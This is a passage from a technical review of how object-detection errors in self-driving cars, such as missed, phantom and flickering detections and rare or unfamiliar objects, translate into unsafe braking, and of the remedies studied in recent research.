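Cost was another reason Tesla chose cameras. Huxiu's *特斯拉FSD入华挑战* (2026), a commentary from a Chinese business site, says a lidar unit cost $75,000 when Tesla made that choice in 2015 and 2016, and that the methods for combining sensors were immature and prone to misjudgements and delays. It says Chinese carmakers now fit lidar to cars that sell for 80,000 to 90,000 yuan (about $12,000). Its claim that switching would make all of Tesla's camera data useless is an exaggeration, since the data could still train the camera half of a combined system. Tesla would, however, need to collect new recordings with the added sensors.

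Neither side has strong public evidence. Tesla cites statistics that it says show FSD is far safer than human drivers. Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, calls the analysis behind them "weak and misleading". As with Waymo's crash rate, even a sound average would reveal little about rare conditions such as fog or glare. Huxiu compares Waymo's 4,000 commercial robotaxis, which use cameras, lidar and radar, with Tesla's few dozen test cars. But the companies also differ in their maps, software and operating areas, so comparing fleet sizes cannot isolate the effect of the sensors.

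A fair test would compare the same cars in fog, dust and glare with the radar on and off, using software properly trained for each setup, and would count both late detections and needless braking. Tesla may already have such results. NHTSA has asked for any validation work in reduced visibility from before or after the 2021 change, and for any comparisons of how different versions or configurations performed.

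## Experiments that insert detection errors and watch the brakes

After a crash, investigators have to find out what the detector reported, as NHTSA is trying to do with Tesla. In an experiment, researchers choose the error themselves. They delete a real vehicle from the object list, add one that does not exist, or make one repeatedly appear and disappear, and then measure how the car responds. Because nearly all of these experiments use simulators and errors designed by the researchers, they are better evidence of how an error leads to bad braking than of how often this happens on the road.

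### A lead vehicle that vanishes

In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) simulated a car with a lidar detector, a simple tracker, cruise control and automatic emergency braking. The emergency brake activates when the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) falls below 1.2 seconds. The inserted errors imitate the effects of deliberate attacks on the sensor, but the brakes would respond in the same way if the errors arose by accident.

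In the highway runs, the team made the vehicle ahead disappear from the software's data for more than 0.4 seconds. Of these runs, 27.3% ended in a collision, compared with none of the runs without inserted errors. The car braked about 0.6 seconds late on average because the software treated the returning vehicle as a new object and restarted its hazard estimate, much as each new label erased the pedestrian's history in Tempe.

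The emergency brake is set to fire 1.2 seconds before a predicted collision, so a delay of 0.6 seconds halves the time left to brake. Suppose the vehicle ahead keeps a constant speed and the car can brake at 6 m/s². If the brake fires on time, it can prevent a collision at closing speeds of up to 14.4 m/s (32 mph). If it fires 0.6 seconds late, the limit falls to 7.2 m/s (16 mph), and a car closing at 14.4 m/s hits the vehicle ahead at a relative speed of about 10 m/s.

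Errors in measured distance can cause such a delay even when the detector still detects the vehicle. When the team made every distance appear 20% too long, the car braked 0.5 seconds late. It made 46% more emergency stops when distances appeared too short.

Some of the paper's baseline figures conflict. Without inserted errors, the paper reports that the time to collision never fell below 1.6 seconds, yet a brake set to fire at 1.2 seconds fired in 6.1% of runs. It also reports in one place that baseline braking never exceeded 6.0 m/s², and in another that it sometimes exceeded 6.5 m/s². The general pattern is plausible, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

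A larger simulation also found that missing an object was the most dangerous error. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) simulated 18,356 crossings of a junction without traffic lights, where the car had to find a gap between five vehicles with the right of way. About 1% of the runs without inserted errors ended in a collision. Hiding one of the crossing vehicles multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, and hiding everything in a wide strip of the car's view multiplied them by 4.9.

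These figures probably understate the danger of a lasting miss, because they include many runs with no inserted error. In half of the test conditions, the software decided at random at the start of each run whether to insert the error, with a probability between 1% and 50%. On average, more than 80% of the runs in those conditions contained no inserted error.

### Stopping for an inserted object

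Ganiuly and colleagues also inserted false obstacles on the highway, and the car made an emergency stop in 41.8% of those runs. In nearly three-quarters of these stops, the false obstacle lasted less than 0.3 seconds. The car never hit anything, but in 38.7% of the runs with false braking, the following time dropped below 1.2 seconds immediately afterwards. That is too short for a typical driver to avoid hitting a car that brakes to a standstill.

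False obstacles can also cause collisions in front of the car. In the junction simulation, a phantom vehicle multiplied the odds of a collision by 2.2, although nobody was driving behind the car. Nascimento and colleagues do not trace individual crashes, but the phantom may have made a safe gap look occupied, so the car slowed down or chose a worse gap.

Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested a real car, a Kia Soul that drove itself with Autoware. It approached a turn at 8 km/h with a safety driver on board, while its lidar data contained a false object. The car's response depended on when the object first appeared:

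- When the object appeared well before the turn, the car stopped early, in a place where other drivers would not expect it.
- When it appeared as the car entered the curve, the car slowed briefly and then stopped in the middle of the turn.
- When it appeared only a few metres ahead, the car made an abrupt emergency stop with high jerk.

Autoware worked as designed in all three cases, because its planner stopped for an obstacle in its path. At 8 km/h even the abrupt stop is fairly harmless, but in the team's simulation, a car travelling at just over 25 km/h stopped within about a second, and the vehicle behind hit it. Yahia and colleagues also warn that the car might alternate between braking and driving on if detections of the false object flickered, though they do not report this happening.

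A later simulation produced similar behaviour. In *MirrorGuard*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) ran Autoware through a similar turn 20 times with a false object. The car stopped every time, but in none of 60 comparison drives. The team traced the whole sequence in one of the two layouts. The detector labelled the object a car, and the planner stopped for it. As the vehicle drew closer, the detector's score fell below 0.35 and the tracker deleted the object, even though the lidar still returned more than 100 points from it in every scan. The vehicle stood still for a median of 0.88 seconds and then moved off.

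The team then added a following car that took 1.75 seconds to react, and it hit the stopping vehicle in all five drives. The halt lasted only about half that reaction time. It is also worrying that the software released the brakes without new evidence that the path was clear. It would have done the same if a real obstacle's score had dropped.

### How much detections flicker

Researchers measured this instability in image classifiers, which assign a label to a whole picture, before they studied its effect on brakes. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) assembled two collections totaling 3,139 sets of video frames, each frame taken within about 0.3 seconds of its set's central frame. Four people checked that the frames in each set looked alike. The classifiers' accuracy was lower on the worst frame in each set than on the central frame, by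 a median of 16 percentage points in one collection and 10 in the other.

A drop of 16 points means that in about one video in six, a classifier that labelled the central frame correctly mislabelled at least one nearly identical neighbour. The test is severe, because each set has about 20 neighbours and one wrong answer is enough to fail. But a braking system also has to deal with the worst frame. Three object detectors lost a median of 14 points on the usual 100-point scale, and they often misplaced the box as well as mislabelling it. Training the classifiers on artificially noisy images did not reduce the drop much. Today's detectors are far better than those of 2019, but they still flicker under some conditions.

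Flashing emergency lights are one such condition. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) filmed a parked car through the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 and ran common detectors on the video. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9. With red and blue lights flashing on its roof, the scores fluctuated and fell below 0.4. One detector gave the car a score of 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on.

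The team used a light sensor to measure the rhythm of a second set of lights. The brightness and the detectors' scores both fluctuated most strongly at about 1.3 cycles per second, which is strong evidence that the lights caused the swings in the scores. The effect was worst in the dark. One detector's score fell as low as 0.59 at night but no lower than 0.95 in full daylight. The effect also depended on the lights used. A blue set barely affected one of the detectors that the red and blue set disrupted.

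Three standard trackers did not make up for the lost detections, even though a tracker should ideally keep track of a parked car while its detection score is low.

The researchers began the work because of 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. Driver distraction was a main factor in those crashes, and the experiment does not explain them because the researchers had no access to Tesla's detector. They measured only the detectors' output and did not test how a car would brake. NHTSA told them it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had "not responded appropriately" to flashing emergency lights.

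Some newer systems replace the object list with a map of which parts of the surrounding space are occupied. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* that camera-based maps of this kind also flicker, and that the flicker harms the vehicle's decisions.

### From flicker to stop-start driving

A flickering detection can make a car brake and speed up repeatedly. Suppose a car approaches a parked vehicle at 10 m/s, and its detector alternately reports the vehicle for 0.4 seconds and loses it for 0.4 seconds, close to the rhythm of the emergency lights. The camera takes ten frames a second. The planner brakes at 6 m/s² once the vehicle has appeared in three frames in a row, and otherwise accelerates at 1 m/s² to return to the car's set speed. The car takes 0.2 seconds to carry out each command.

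| Time in the cycle | Detector | Planner's command | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 s | reports the vehicle | speed up, because three frames have not yet arrived | speeds up |
| 0.2–0.4 s | reports the vehicle | brake | still speeds up |
| 0.4–0.6 s | reports nothing | speed up | brakes |
| 0.6–0.8 s | reports nothing | speed up | speeds up |

The cycle then repeats. Because of the delays, the car brakes only while the detector reports an empty road, and speeds up while it reports the vehicle. Each cycle cuts the speed by 1.2 m/s and adds back 0.6 m/s, an average deceleration of only 0.75 m/s². At that rate the car needs about 67 metres to stop, compared with about 12 metres, including the delays, if detections were steady.

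The three-frame rule makes this case worse. If the planner braked at the first detection, the car would brake for half of each cycle and stop in about 20 metres. It would also help if the car held its speed between bursts of braking instead of speeding up as soon as the planner lost the obstacle. It would then stop in about 33 metres instead of 67.

Real emergency braking systems often keep braking once they start, which prevents this cycle, and detections tend to become steadier as the car gets closer. But Ganiuly and colleagues found similar behaviour in their simulation. When detections alternated from frame to frame, the car swung between braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs, and in 61.2% of runs where another vehicle cut in.

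Small distance errors can also make an emergency brake switch on and off, even if the object stays detected. If a car is closing at 10 m/s on a vehicle 12 metres ahead, the time to collision is 1.2 seconds. If the brake's threshold is also 1.2 seconds, a distance estimate that wavers between 11.5 and 12.5 metres, an error of at most about 4%, will switch it on and off.

### What three frames in a row can filter out

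The usual defence against brief false alarms is a persistence gate, which triggers braking only when an obstacle is detected in several consecutive frames. If each frame has a probability *p* of containing a false alarm and the errors are independent, the probability of three in a row is *p*³. With *p* at one in a thousand, a camera that takes ten frames a second produces 36 false alarms an hour. A three-frame gate reduces this to about one in 28,000 hours. Waiting for the third frame delays braking by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 6 metres.

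The reduction is this large only because the errors are independent. If a shadow or a steel plate causes the first false alarm, it will probably still be there a tenth of a second later. If a false alarm continues from one frame into the next with probability *q*, the share of false alarms that last at least three frames is *q*².

| Chance that a false alarm continues into the next frame | Share that passes a three-frame gate |
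|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 1 in a million |
| 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 100% (one cause spoils every frame) | 100% |

In the simulation by Ganiuly and colleagues, a three-frame gate cut false emergency braking by 63.7%. About 36% of the false stops remained, which corresponds to a *q* of about 60%. This figure would be different on a real road, because the researchers chose how long the false obstacles lasted. But it shows how far a gate's performance can fall short of *p*³ when errors occur in consecutive frames.

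A longer gate would block more of these errors but would also delay braking for real obstacles. When Nascimento and colleagues delayed all of the car's information about other vehicles by 0.29 or 0.58 seconds, the odds of a collision rose by a factor of 1.8. A gate is less harmful because it delays only information about new objects. In Tempe, Uber's system held off braking for one second.

The gate also delays braking longest for the obstacles that are hardest to detect, because every miss restarts the count. If the detector finds a real obstacle in 90% of frames, it takes an average of 3.7 frames to get three detections in a row. If it finds the obstacle in only half the frames, it takes an average of 14, or 1.3 seconds from the first frame to the last. A car at 30 m/s travels 39 metres in that time.

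One remedy is to accept an obstacle after any three detections in the last five frames. If the detector finds the obstacle in half of the frames, this rule confirms it within five frames 50% of the time, compared with 25% for a rule that requires three in a row. Independent false alarms become about ten times as likely to pass, but their probability is still tiny, at about 10*p*³, where *p* is the chance of a false alarm in one frame. Neither rule filters out false alarms that have a lasting cause.

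Another safeguard is to keep an established object on the list when the detector briefly misses it. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video on small computers, does this for up to two consecutive misses if the object's last real detection scored at least 0.5. Without this rule, a single miss can remove an object from the list, and it then disappears for several frames because it has to qualify again.

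Keeping an undetected object for two frames would not be enough in the stop-start example, where the flashing lights cause four-frame gaps in detection. A tracker that keeps objects longer could cover those gaps. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops an object only after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses then lead to a crash with the stopped car ahead. But such a tracker is just as slow to drop a false object, so the car may keep braking for something the detector no longer reports.

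### Separate thresholds for starting and ending braking

A planner with a single threshold changes its decision whenever the measurement crosses that threshold. Hysteresis uses two thresholds, a higher one to start braking and a lower one to release the brakes. Suppose an obstacle scores 0.62, 0.47, 0.66, 0.41, 0.58 and 0.45 in six successive frames. With a single threshold of 0.5, the planner switches the brakes on and off in alternate frames. If braking starts at 0.6 and ends only below 0.3, the car brakes throughout.

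The same idea works for time to collision. If braking starts at 1.2 seconds and ends only above 2 seconds, the half-metre errors in the earlier example would not affect it, and it would continue as the car slows down. With one threshold, the first moments of braking can raise the time to collision just enough to release the brake, and the car then closes in until it has to brake again.

With hysteresis, a strict starting threshold delays the response to a real obstacle whose score rises slowly, and a loose ending threshold prolongs false alarms. Hysteresis also fails if a real obstacle's score drops below the ending threshold, as in the frame where a detector gave the flashing car 0.03. The planner would then also have to wait a minimum time before releasing the brakes, for example until the object has been undetected for 0.8 seconds.

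With that minimum time, a brief false alarm slows the car much more. Suppose a false object appears in exactly three frames and the car brakes at 6 m/s². If braking ends with the next frame, the car loses 0.6 m/s (about 1 mph). If it continues until 0.8 seconds after the last detection, the car loses 4.8 m/s (11 mph), and a driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react loses about 7 metres of following distance. Freightliner's old software was an extreme case because it could brake to a standstill after the obstacle had moved away.

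Ganiuly and colleagues tried two ways to steady the brakes, but did not test separate thresholds. Limiting how quickly the braking command could change eliminated the swings in 78.5% of affected runs, though a strict limit also makes emergency stops longer. The other method slowed the car whenever its detections became unstable. This reduced collisions after a vehicle vanished from the detections from 27.3% to 9.4% of highway runs, and lengthened journeys by 6.8%.

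With both methods and the three-frame gate switched on, collisions across all scenarios fell by 68.9% and false emergency stops by 54.1%. The paper does not report how the gate alone affected collisions after a miss, which is where its drawback should appear.

Software can also examine the current frame more closely instead of waiting for the next one. In *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the software inserts imaginary objects into the planner's data while the car is driving. It examines part of the image at higher resolution if an object there would change the planner's decision, or if the current decision depends on a detection there. In one recorded scene, the software's initial estimate was that the car was closing on a truck fast enough to need to slow down. On closer examination, it found that the car was closing more slowly, and the planner kept its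 speed.

On three sets of recorded driving data, the method reached the same braking decision as a full high-resolution search in about 98% of frames, using roughly a quarter of the pixels. This figure measures agreement with the high-resolution detector, not with what was on the road, so if that detector also mistakes a shadow for a car, the closer look will confirm the false alarm.

### A brake designed to avoid needless stops

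*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* evaluates a complete design for a last-resort brake that has its own lidar, is separate from the main driving software, and works at speeds of 3 to 30 km/h. The lidar scans ten times a second, and most of the braking rules require a danger to persist for two or three scans in a row. The team simulated 200,000 encounters with a braking vehicle ahead and 200,000 with a pedestrian-sized object crossing the car's path.

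| | Vehicle ahead | Object crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable collisions | 140,292 | 34,663 |
| No brake command | 75 (0.05%) | 8,387 (24.2%) |
| Harmless encounters | 18 | 71,497 |
| Needless brake command | 4 | 799 (1.12%) |

The brake almost never missed a vehicle ahead, because the simulation gave it a reliable track from the first scan. The 75 misses occurred during slow approaches to a stopped vehicle, when the danger did not look urgent until contact. The false-alarm rate for this case means little because it is based on only 18 harmless encounters.

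The system has much less time to react to an object that crosses its path. For the first two scans, it has no valid estimate of the object's movement. After three scans, an object in the path is no longer enough to trigger braking, and a collision must also look urgent. For something as narrow as a pedestrian, that happens only when the gap is already small.

The 24.2% figure includes only the cases without a brake command, so it understates how many collisions the system would fail to prevent. When the system did issue a command, it did so on average 0.35 seconds before the car would have hit the object without braking. The simulated brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and then build up force gradually. A car at 20 km/h that received the command this late would still hit the object at about 18 km/h, unless the object had moved clear.

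The researchers chose the settings to keep needless emergency stops rare. The rate was still 1.12%, or one needless stop in about 89 harmless crossings, which could happen daily on a busy campus. Those crossings were all fairly close, with the car and the object reaching the same spot within about three seconds of each other, so the rate over all pedestrians would be lower.

Flicker could make both errors more common. The simulation adds random noise to distances and speeds, but once an object is visible it never drops out of a scan. On the road, a dropout could restart the count of consecutive scans and delay braking further.

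The researchers accept the misses because the main driving software should handle any crossing that stays visible for several scans. They reserve the separate brake for sudden intrusions that the main sensors cannot process in time. This division of work is reasonable if the main software rarely misses the same pedestrians, but the simulation does not include that software.

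## Why the failures gather in rare situations

Inserting an error shows how a car reacts to it, but not why real detectors make such errors. Many documented failures involve something unusual, such as a towed pickup or a chain across a driveway. This pattern may be partly due to selection, because engineers fix common failures early and strange ones attract more attention. But detectors also do much worse on rare objects in benchmark tests, where nobody picks out the failures afterwards.

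"Rare" here means rare in the training data. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) tested SAM3, a recent general-purpose model for outlining objects, on scenes that standard benchmarks underrepresent. The model failed on things that are routine in those places, including local emergency vehicles. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, similarly defines edge cases in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* as things that the training data underrepresents. He also writes that any mistake made without an equipment defect is an edge case by definition. Because that definition counts every such mistake as an edge case, testing whether failures gather in rare situations requires counting the training examples before counting the errors.

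### What an average leaves out

Training adjusts a detector to reduce its average error over all the labelled examples. In nuScenes, a public set of labelled driving recordings, the most common class has 1,670 times as many labels as the rarest. If the detector makes errors equally often on both, halving the error rate for the most common class improves the average 1,670 times as much as halving it for the rarest. Unless engineers give the rare classes extra weight, training will mostly improve the common ones.

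*Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) groups the 18 nuScenes classes by their number of labels. Its latest version includes detectors from 2026. The table gives average precision on a 100-point scale, and misses and false alarms both lower the score.

| Detector | Common (over 50,000 labels) | Medium | Rare (under 5,000 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint, lidar only | 76.4 | 43.1 | 3.5 |
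| CCF, camera and lidar, 2026 | 79.8 | 56.2 | 9.2 |
| The team's own method, camera and lidar | 80.7 | 64.0 | 29.2 |
| The same method with perfect camera boxes and labels | 85.9 | 73.9 | 73.6 |

CCF is a strong modern detector, yet it scores nearly nine times as high on common classes as on rare ones. The last row helps to explain why. Its 3D boxes still come from the lidar detector, but with perfect camera labels, rare classes score almost as well as medium ones. The lidar detector must therefore have located most of the rare objects but lacked the ability to recognise them.

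The confusions also fit the averaging explanation, because detectors most often mistake a rare object for the dominant class in its group, such as an emergency vehicle for a car. This is partly reassuring, since a vehicle should brake for either, but the label also affects the predicted path, as the Tempe crash showed. Rare objects also differ from common ones in more than frequency. Many, such as strollers and debris, are small and return few lidar points.

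Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) provides the theory behind this. Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many kinds of example, a few common and most rare, and assumes that a model may do badly on a kind until it has seen at least one example of it. In a numerical illustration, there are 50,000 kinds, and the second most common appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often as the first, and so on. In a training set of 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind.

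One example doesn't show whether a kind is merely uncommon or so rare that it will never matter, so a model has to memorise both to come close to the best possible accuracy. In the illustration, the error rate of a model that doesn't is about 7 percentage points higher than the lowest possible. Feldman's results also imply that anything that limits memorisation, such as compressing a model, can reduce accuracy more on rare kinds than on common ones. This could matter in a car, where the model has to run quickly on limited hardware.

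Under the Good–Turing estimate, a standard rule in statistics, the share of examples whose kind has appeared only once is roughly the chance that the next example will be of a kind not yet seen. Since that share is 17% after 50,000 examples, about one new example in six would still be of an unseen kind.

The theory concerns classification in a simplified setting. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, notes that it is unclear how well such results apply to typical datasets. The nuScenes scores support the general idea but do not test the formula.

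### Objects that no label fits

A detector with a fixed list of labels has no correct label for an object outside the list. It can give the object a wrong label or treat it as background. It may even have learned to ignore such objects, because nobody had drawn boxes around them in the training images.

*CODA*, an early study by Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), collected 1,500 road scenes with almost 6,000 unusual objects, such as dogs, strollers and overturned vehicles. The best standard detector achieved an average recall of 12.8%, where recall is the share of objects found. This figure makes the detectors look worse than they are, because more than 90% of the objects belonged to classes that were not on their lists and that they therefore could not identify. But the team also tried methods designed to find unlisted objects, and none did so consistently.

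Labelling a type of obstacle helps detectors find it. *ROD-Dataset* (2026) collects obstacles that endanger pedestrians, including manhole covers, plant pots and bicycle racks, which most detectors have no class for. Six small detectors trained on it each found more than 86% of the obstacles in its test images, so these objects are not unusually hard to detect. However, the images show a pedestrian's viewpoint, and the test images came from the same collection as the training images. This approach also requires somebody to think of each class in advance.

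### Familiar objects in unfamiliar surroundings

An object can be hard to detect in an unusual place even if it has a label and thousands of training examples, because detectors also use the surroundings as evidence. This usually helps. According to the literature review *Context in object detection* (2025), context narrows down where a model has to look and which objects are likely to be there. When Ma and colleagues had a second model classify each object from a cropped image, the overall score fell from 39.2 to 34.0, probably because the crops removed useful context.

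In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) measured how much this reliance increases misses. They cut objects out of everyday photographs, placed them on new natural backgrounds, and ran five detectors on the resulting images. Misses rose by 90% to 227%, so a detector that normally missed 10% of such objects would miss 19% to 33%.

The detector produced no candidate box at all for most of the missed objects, so lowering the confidence threshold would recover few of them. False alarms fell by 33% to 61%, but this may be partly because the researchers chose backgrounds with no detectable objects.

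Cutting and pasting could itself confuse a detector, so the team also sorted the objects in unaltered photographs by how strongly each is associated with that kind of scene. The surroundings affected detection there too. In the altered photographs, new backgrounds lowered average precision by 7% to 22%, while moving an object to another spot in its original photograph lowered it by 6%. Rotating an object in place lowered it by 43%. A detector trained mostly on upright vehicles may have similar trouble with an overturned one, although these photographs do not come from driving.

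A person's appearance can mislead a detector in the same way. Koopman's team tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. The system had learned to associate yellow with things other than people. The reflective strips in the insurance institute's track tests may have had a similar effect.

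Learned associations can also cause false alarms. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) traces false alarms on construction sites to models that predict danger from which things usually appear together instead of where they are. On a road, a similar model might report a hazard whenever it detects a worker near a machine, even if both are well clear of the lane.

### Errors that survive the filters

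The safeguards in a driving system also concentrate its failures in rare situations. Trackers and persistence gates remove errors that last only one or two frames, which can occur in any scene. The remaining errors come mostly from scenes where one cause produces an error in every frame.

Suppose one object in 1,000 is so odd that the detector misses it in 90% of frames, while it misses ordinary objects in 5% of frames. Apart from this difference, the misses are independent.

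| | Ordinary objects | Odd objects |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all objects | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Share of missed frames | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| Share of objects missed five frames in a row | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

Odd objects cause less than 2% of the single-frame misses but almost all of the misses long enough to be dangerous. An engineer who tried to reduce the average error per frame would therefore work almost entirely on ordinary objects and prevent few of the dangerous misses.

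A second model or sensor helps less if the same oddity affects both. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) found that separately trained networks tend to fail on the same examples, even when their input images show an object from different directions. The networks classified handwritten digits, so the result does not apply directly to cameras and radar, which differ from each other much more.

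Unusual things also tend to occur together. *Dash2Sim* (2026) gives the example of road works, which may combine rare objects such as arrow boards, lane closures that contradict the map, and workers who direct traffic by hand. The detector, the map and the prediction software can then all fail at once. If each failed independently in 1% of scenes, all three would fail in one scene in a million. But if road works make up 1% of scenes and each component fails independently in half of those, all three fail in one scene in 800.

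### 10,000 kinds of rare event

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual event, each of which occurs once in a million miles. Any one kind seems negligible, but together they are common:

10,000 × 1/1,000,000 per mile = 1/100 per mile

A vehicle might face 10,000 equally common kinds of rare situation and meet one of them every 100 miles. If engineers fixed 100 kinds, they would remove only 1% of the events, and the vehicle would still meet an unfixed one about every 101 miles. Koopman described this difficulty in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) as an obstacle to developing self-driving cars by repeatedly driving them and fixing the failures.

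For a large fleet, however, these numbers are encouraging. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in mid-2025. At that pace, they would meet each kind about twice a week, and nearly all 10,000 within five weeks.

Now suppose there are 10 million kinds, each occurring once in a billion miles. A vehicle would still meet one every 100 miles, but in a year the same fleet would meet only about a tenth of the kinds, and few of them more than once. Fixing each kind after its first appearance would hardly change what happened the following year.

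A passenger could not tell these two situations apart, but a company could by checking what share of each month's unusual events belong to a kind already in its records. A rising share would mean that the records were covering more of the rare situations the fleet encounters.

### 300 million miles to check one kind

Once engineers have fixed a kind of event, they still have to find out whether the fix works. If a vehicle fails in a share *p* of encounters, the chance of no failures in *n* independent encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence:

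(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

To show that a vehicle fails in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters with a rare situation, a company needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure. If the situation occurs once every 100,000 miles, that takes 300 million miles, or almost three years at two million miles a week. One failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 encounters, or 470 million miles.

The software would have to stay the same throughout. Koopman (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing list message, that every software update or change in the surroundings could invalidate the earlier experience. In another message of the same title in that discussion, a co-author of a 1993 analysis recalls a similar result for aircraft, that the hours flown before certification added almost nothing to what people already believed about whether an aircraft would have fewer than one accident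 in a billion hours.

Track tests and simulation can produce 3,000 encounters much faster. They are the only practical way to check most fixes, but they cover only the variations testers thought of.

### Searching the recordings

The most direct remedy is to find rare scenes in recorded driving, label them and train on them. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo does this. In one trial, an automatic search of 6,391,012 miles kept 6,888, and human reviewers then kept about 30% of those, leaving 0.03% of the original distance. The published dataset has 4,021 segments, with scenes that include construction zones, animals, debris and cyclists losing control.

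The 0.03% figure depends on which categories the team searched for, so it doesn't measure how common rare situations are overall. The search also relies on the output of Waymo's own detection and tracking software, so it may miss obstacles that the software never reported, which are the most useful examples for improving a detector.

*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such searches miss. Annotators checked 423,798 street images by hand for 90 rare classes, such as wheelchairs, deer and concrete mixers. This took more than a minute per image, or over 7,000 hours in total. The team then tested how well existing models could find the same images from a description.

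The best model reached a mean average precision of 14.27%. A score of 100% would mean ranking every relevant image above all others. If a class appeared in 100 images, the model's top 100 results contained about 18 of them on average. Training another model on the labelled images raised its precision from 9.14% to 12.06%. Searching can therefore help a company collect some examples of a known class, but the company cannot assume it has found most of them.

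Training on rare scenes also does not guarantee a large improvement. On an internal Waymo test of difficult scenes, a simple model's score rose from 7.14 to 7.22 out of 10 after training on about 2,000 rare segments from the new dataset. Adding input from more cameras gave the same gain. A stronger model or a larger dataset might produce a larger one.

### Making the examples instead

With synthetic scenes, engineers don't have to search for rare objects, because they can place any object on any road and already know where it is. The results depend on how much variety the scenes add. Ma and colleagues report that pasting copies of rare objects into lidar scenes improves detection of moderately rare classes, such as bicycles, but does little for the rarest, such as strollers and debris. Copies of the same few strollers add training examples but no information about what other strollers look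 like.

Changing the surroundings seems to work better. Zlotnikov and colleagues trained detectors on images in which they had separated objects from their usual context. Every detector trained this way did better than the one trained only on the original images, on both altered and unaltered test images. The training recovered part of the lost performance, which supports the explanation that detectors rely too heavily on context.

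Simulated scenes can also start from real ones. *Dash2Sim* turns dashcam videos of road works into driving simulations, so the layouts are ones road crews have used. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes a related approach, in which the company looks for failures and generates training scenes to target them. Koopman expects generated data to help with some unusual combinations but not to be enough, because a generative model also learns from the statistics of existing data and may rarely produce what that data lacks.

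### Detecting that something is there

Software can use lidar to find occupied space, so a vehicle can avoid an object without identifying it. Li and colleagues used one such method to find candidates for *CODA*. It removes the ground points and groups the remaining points by the angles between them. It needs no labelled examples, so an unlisted object can form a group as easily as a car.

However, the method finds far too much. The team searched about a million scenes this way and used trained models to discard background and familiar objects, which left about 100,000 scenes. Reviewers found a valid unusual obstacle in 1,057 of them, or about one in 100. A vehicle could discard many of the other detections by checking whether they were in its path, but it would still have to decide whether a group of points was a plastic bag, steam or a concrete block. The method can also fail to group the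 few scattered points from a chain.

Mapping occupied space may work better as a check on the detector than as a replacement for it. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) proposes a simple monitor that uses a second sensor to map occupied space and compares the map with the detector's object list. A listed object with no occupied space at its location suggests a false alarm, and occupied space with no listed object suggests a miss. According to the paper, a monitor simpler than the main system can catch only some of that system's errors.

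### Flagging what is unfamiliar

A model can also learn to mark objects as unknown. *WayPOP* (Mohan, Luz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inserting about 670 different unlisted objects into real Waymo recordings. It scored each method on panoptic quality, which combines how many objects the method finds, how many it reports wrongly and how accurately it outlines them.

The best method scored 34.6 on unknown objects and 45.1 on known classes. When it found an unknown object, it usually outlined the object well. Its score was low because it missed too many unknown objects and reported too many false ones. Its detection result is equivalent to finding 43 of 100 unknown objects and adding 57 false ones.

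The three better methods had trained on street scenes with unrelated objects pasted in, while the weakest, which scored 9.3, had not. This suggests that artificial examples can teach a model to recognise unfamiliar things in general, although the methods also differ in design. The test objects were artificial too, so the better methods may have succeeded partly by recognising traces of the insertion.

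False alarms are a serious problem because unfamiliar objects are rare. Suppose one object in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a method flags 90% of those but also 1% of ordinary objects. Then fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows earlier methods flagging tree trunks in a forest as unknown objects. Its method avoids this error and still finds armchairs, fallen branches and yoga mats. A vehicle could respond to such flags by slowing slightly or looking more closely, but it should not make an emergency stop for each one.

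### What large vision-language models add

Vision-language models learn from huge collections of images and text, so they may know what a mattress is even if none appears in their driving data, but they can still be poor detectors. Mohan and colleagues tested five models that accept written labels, using a list that included "debris" and "road hazard". Four scored 1 or less on unknown objects, mostly because they suppressed anything outside their familiar categories or could not locate an object from such a general description. The fifth scored 30.9, but its score changed considerably with the wording of the labels.

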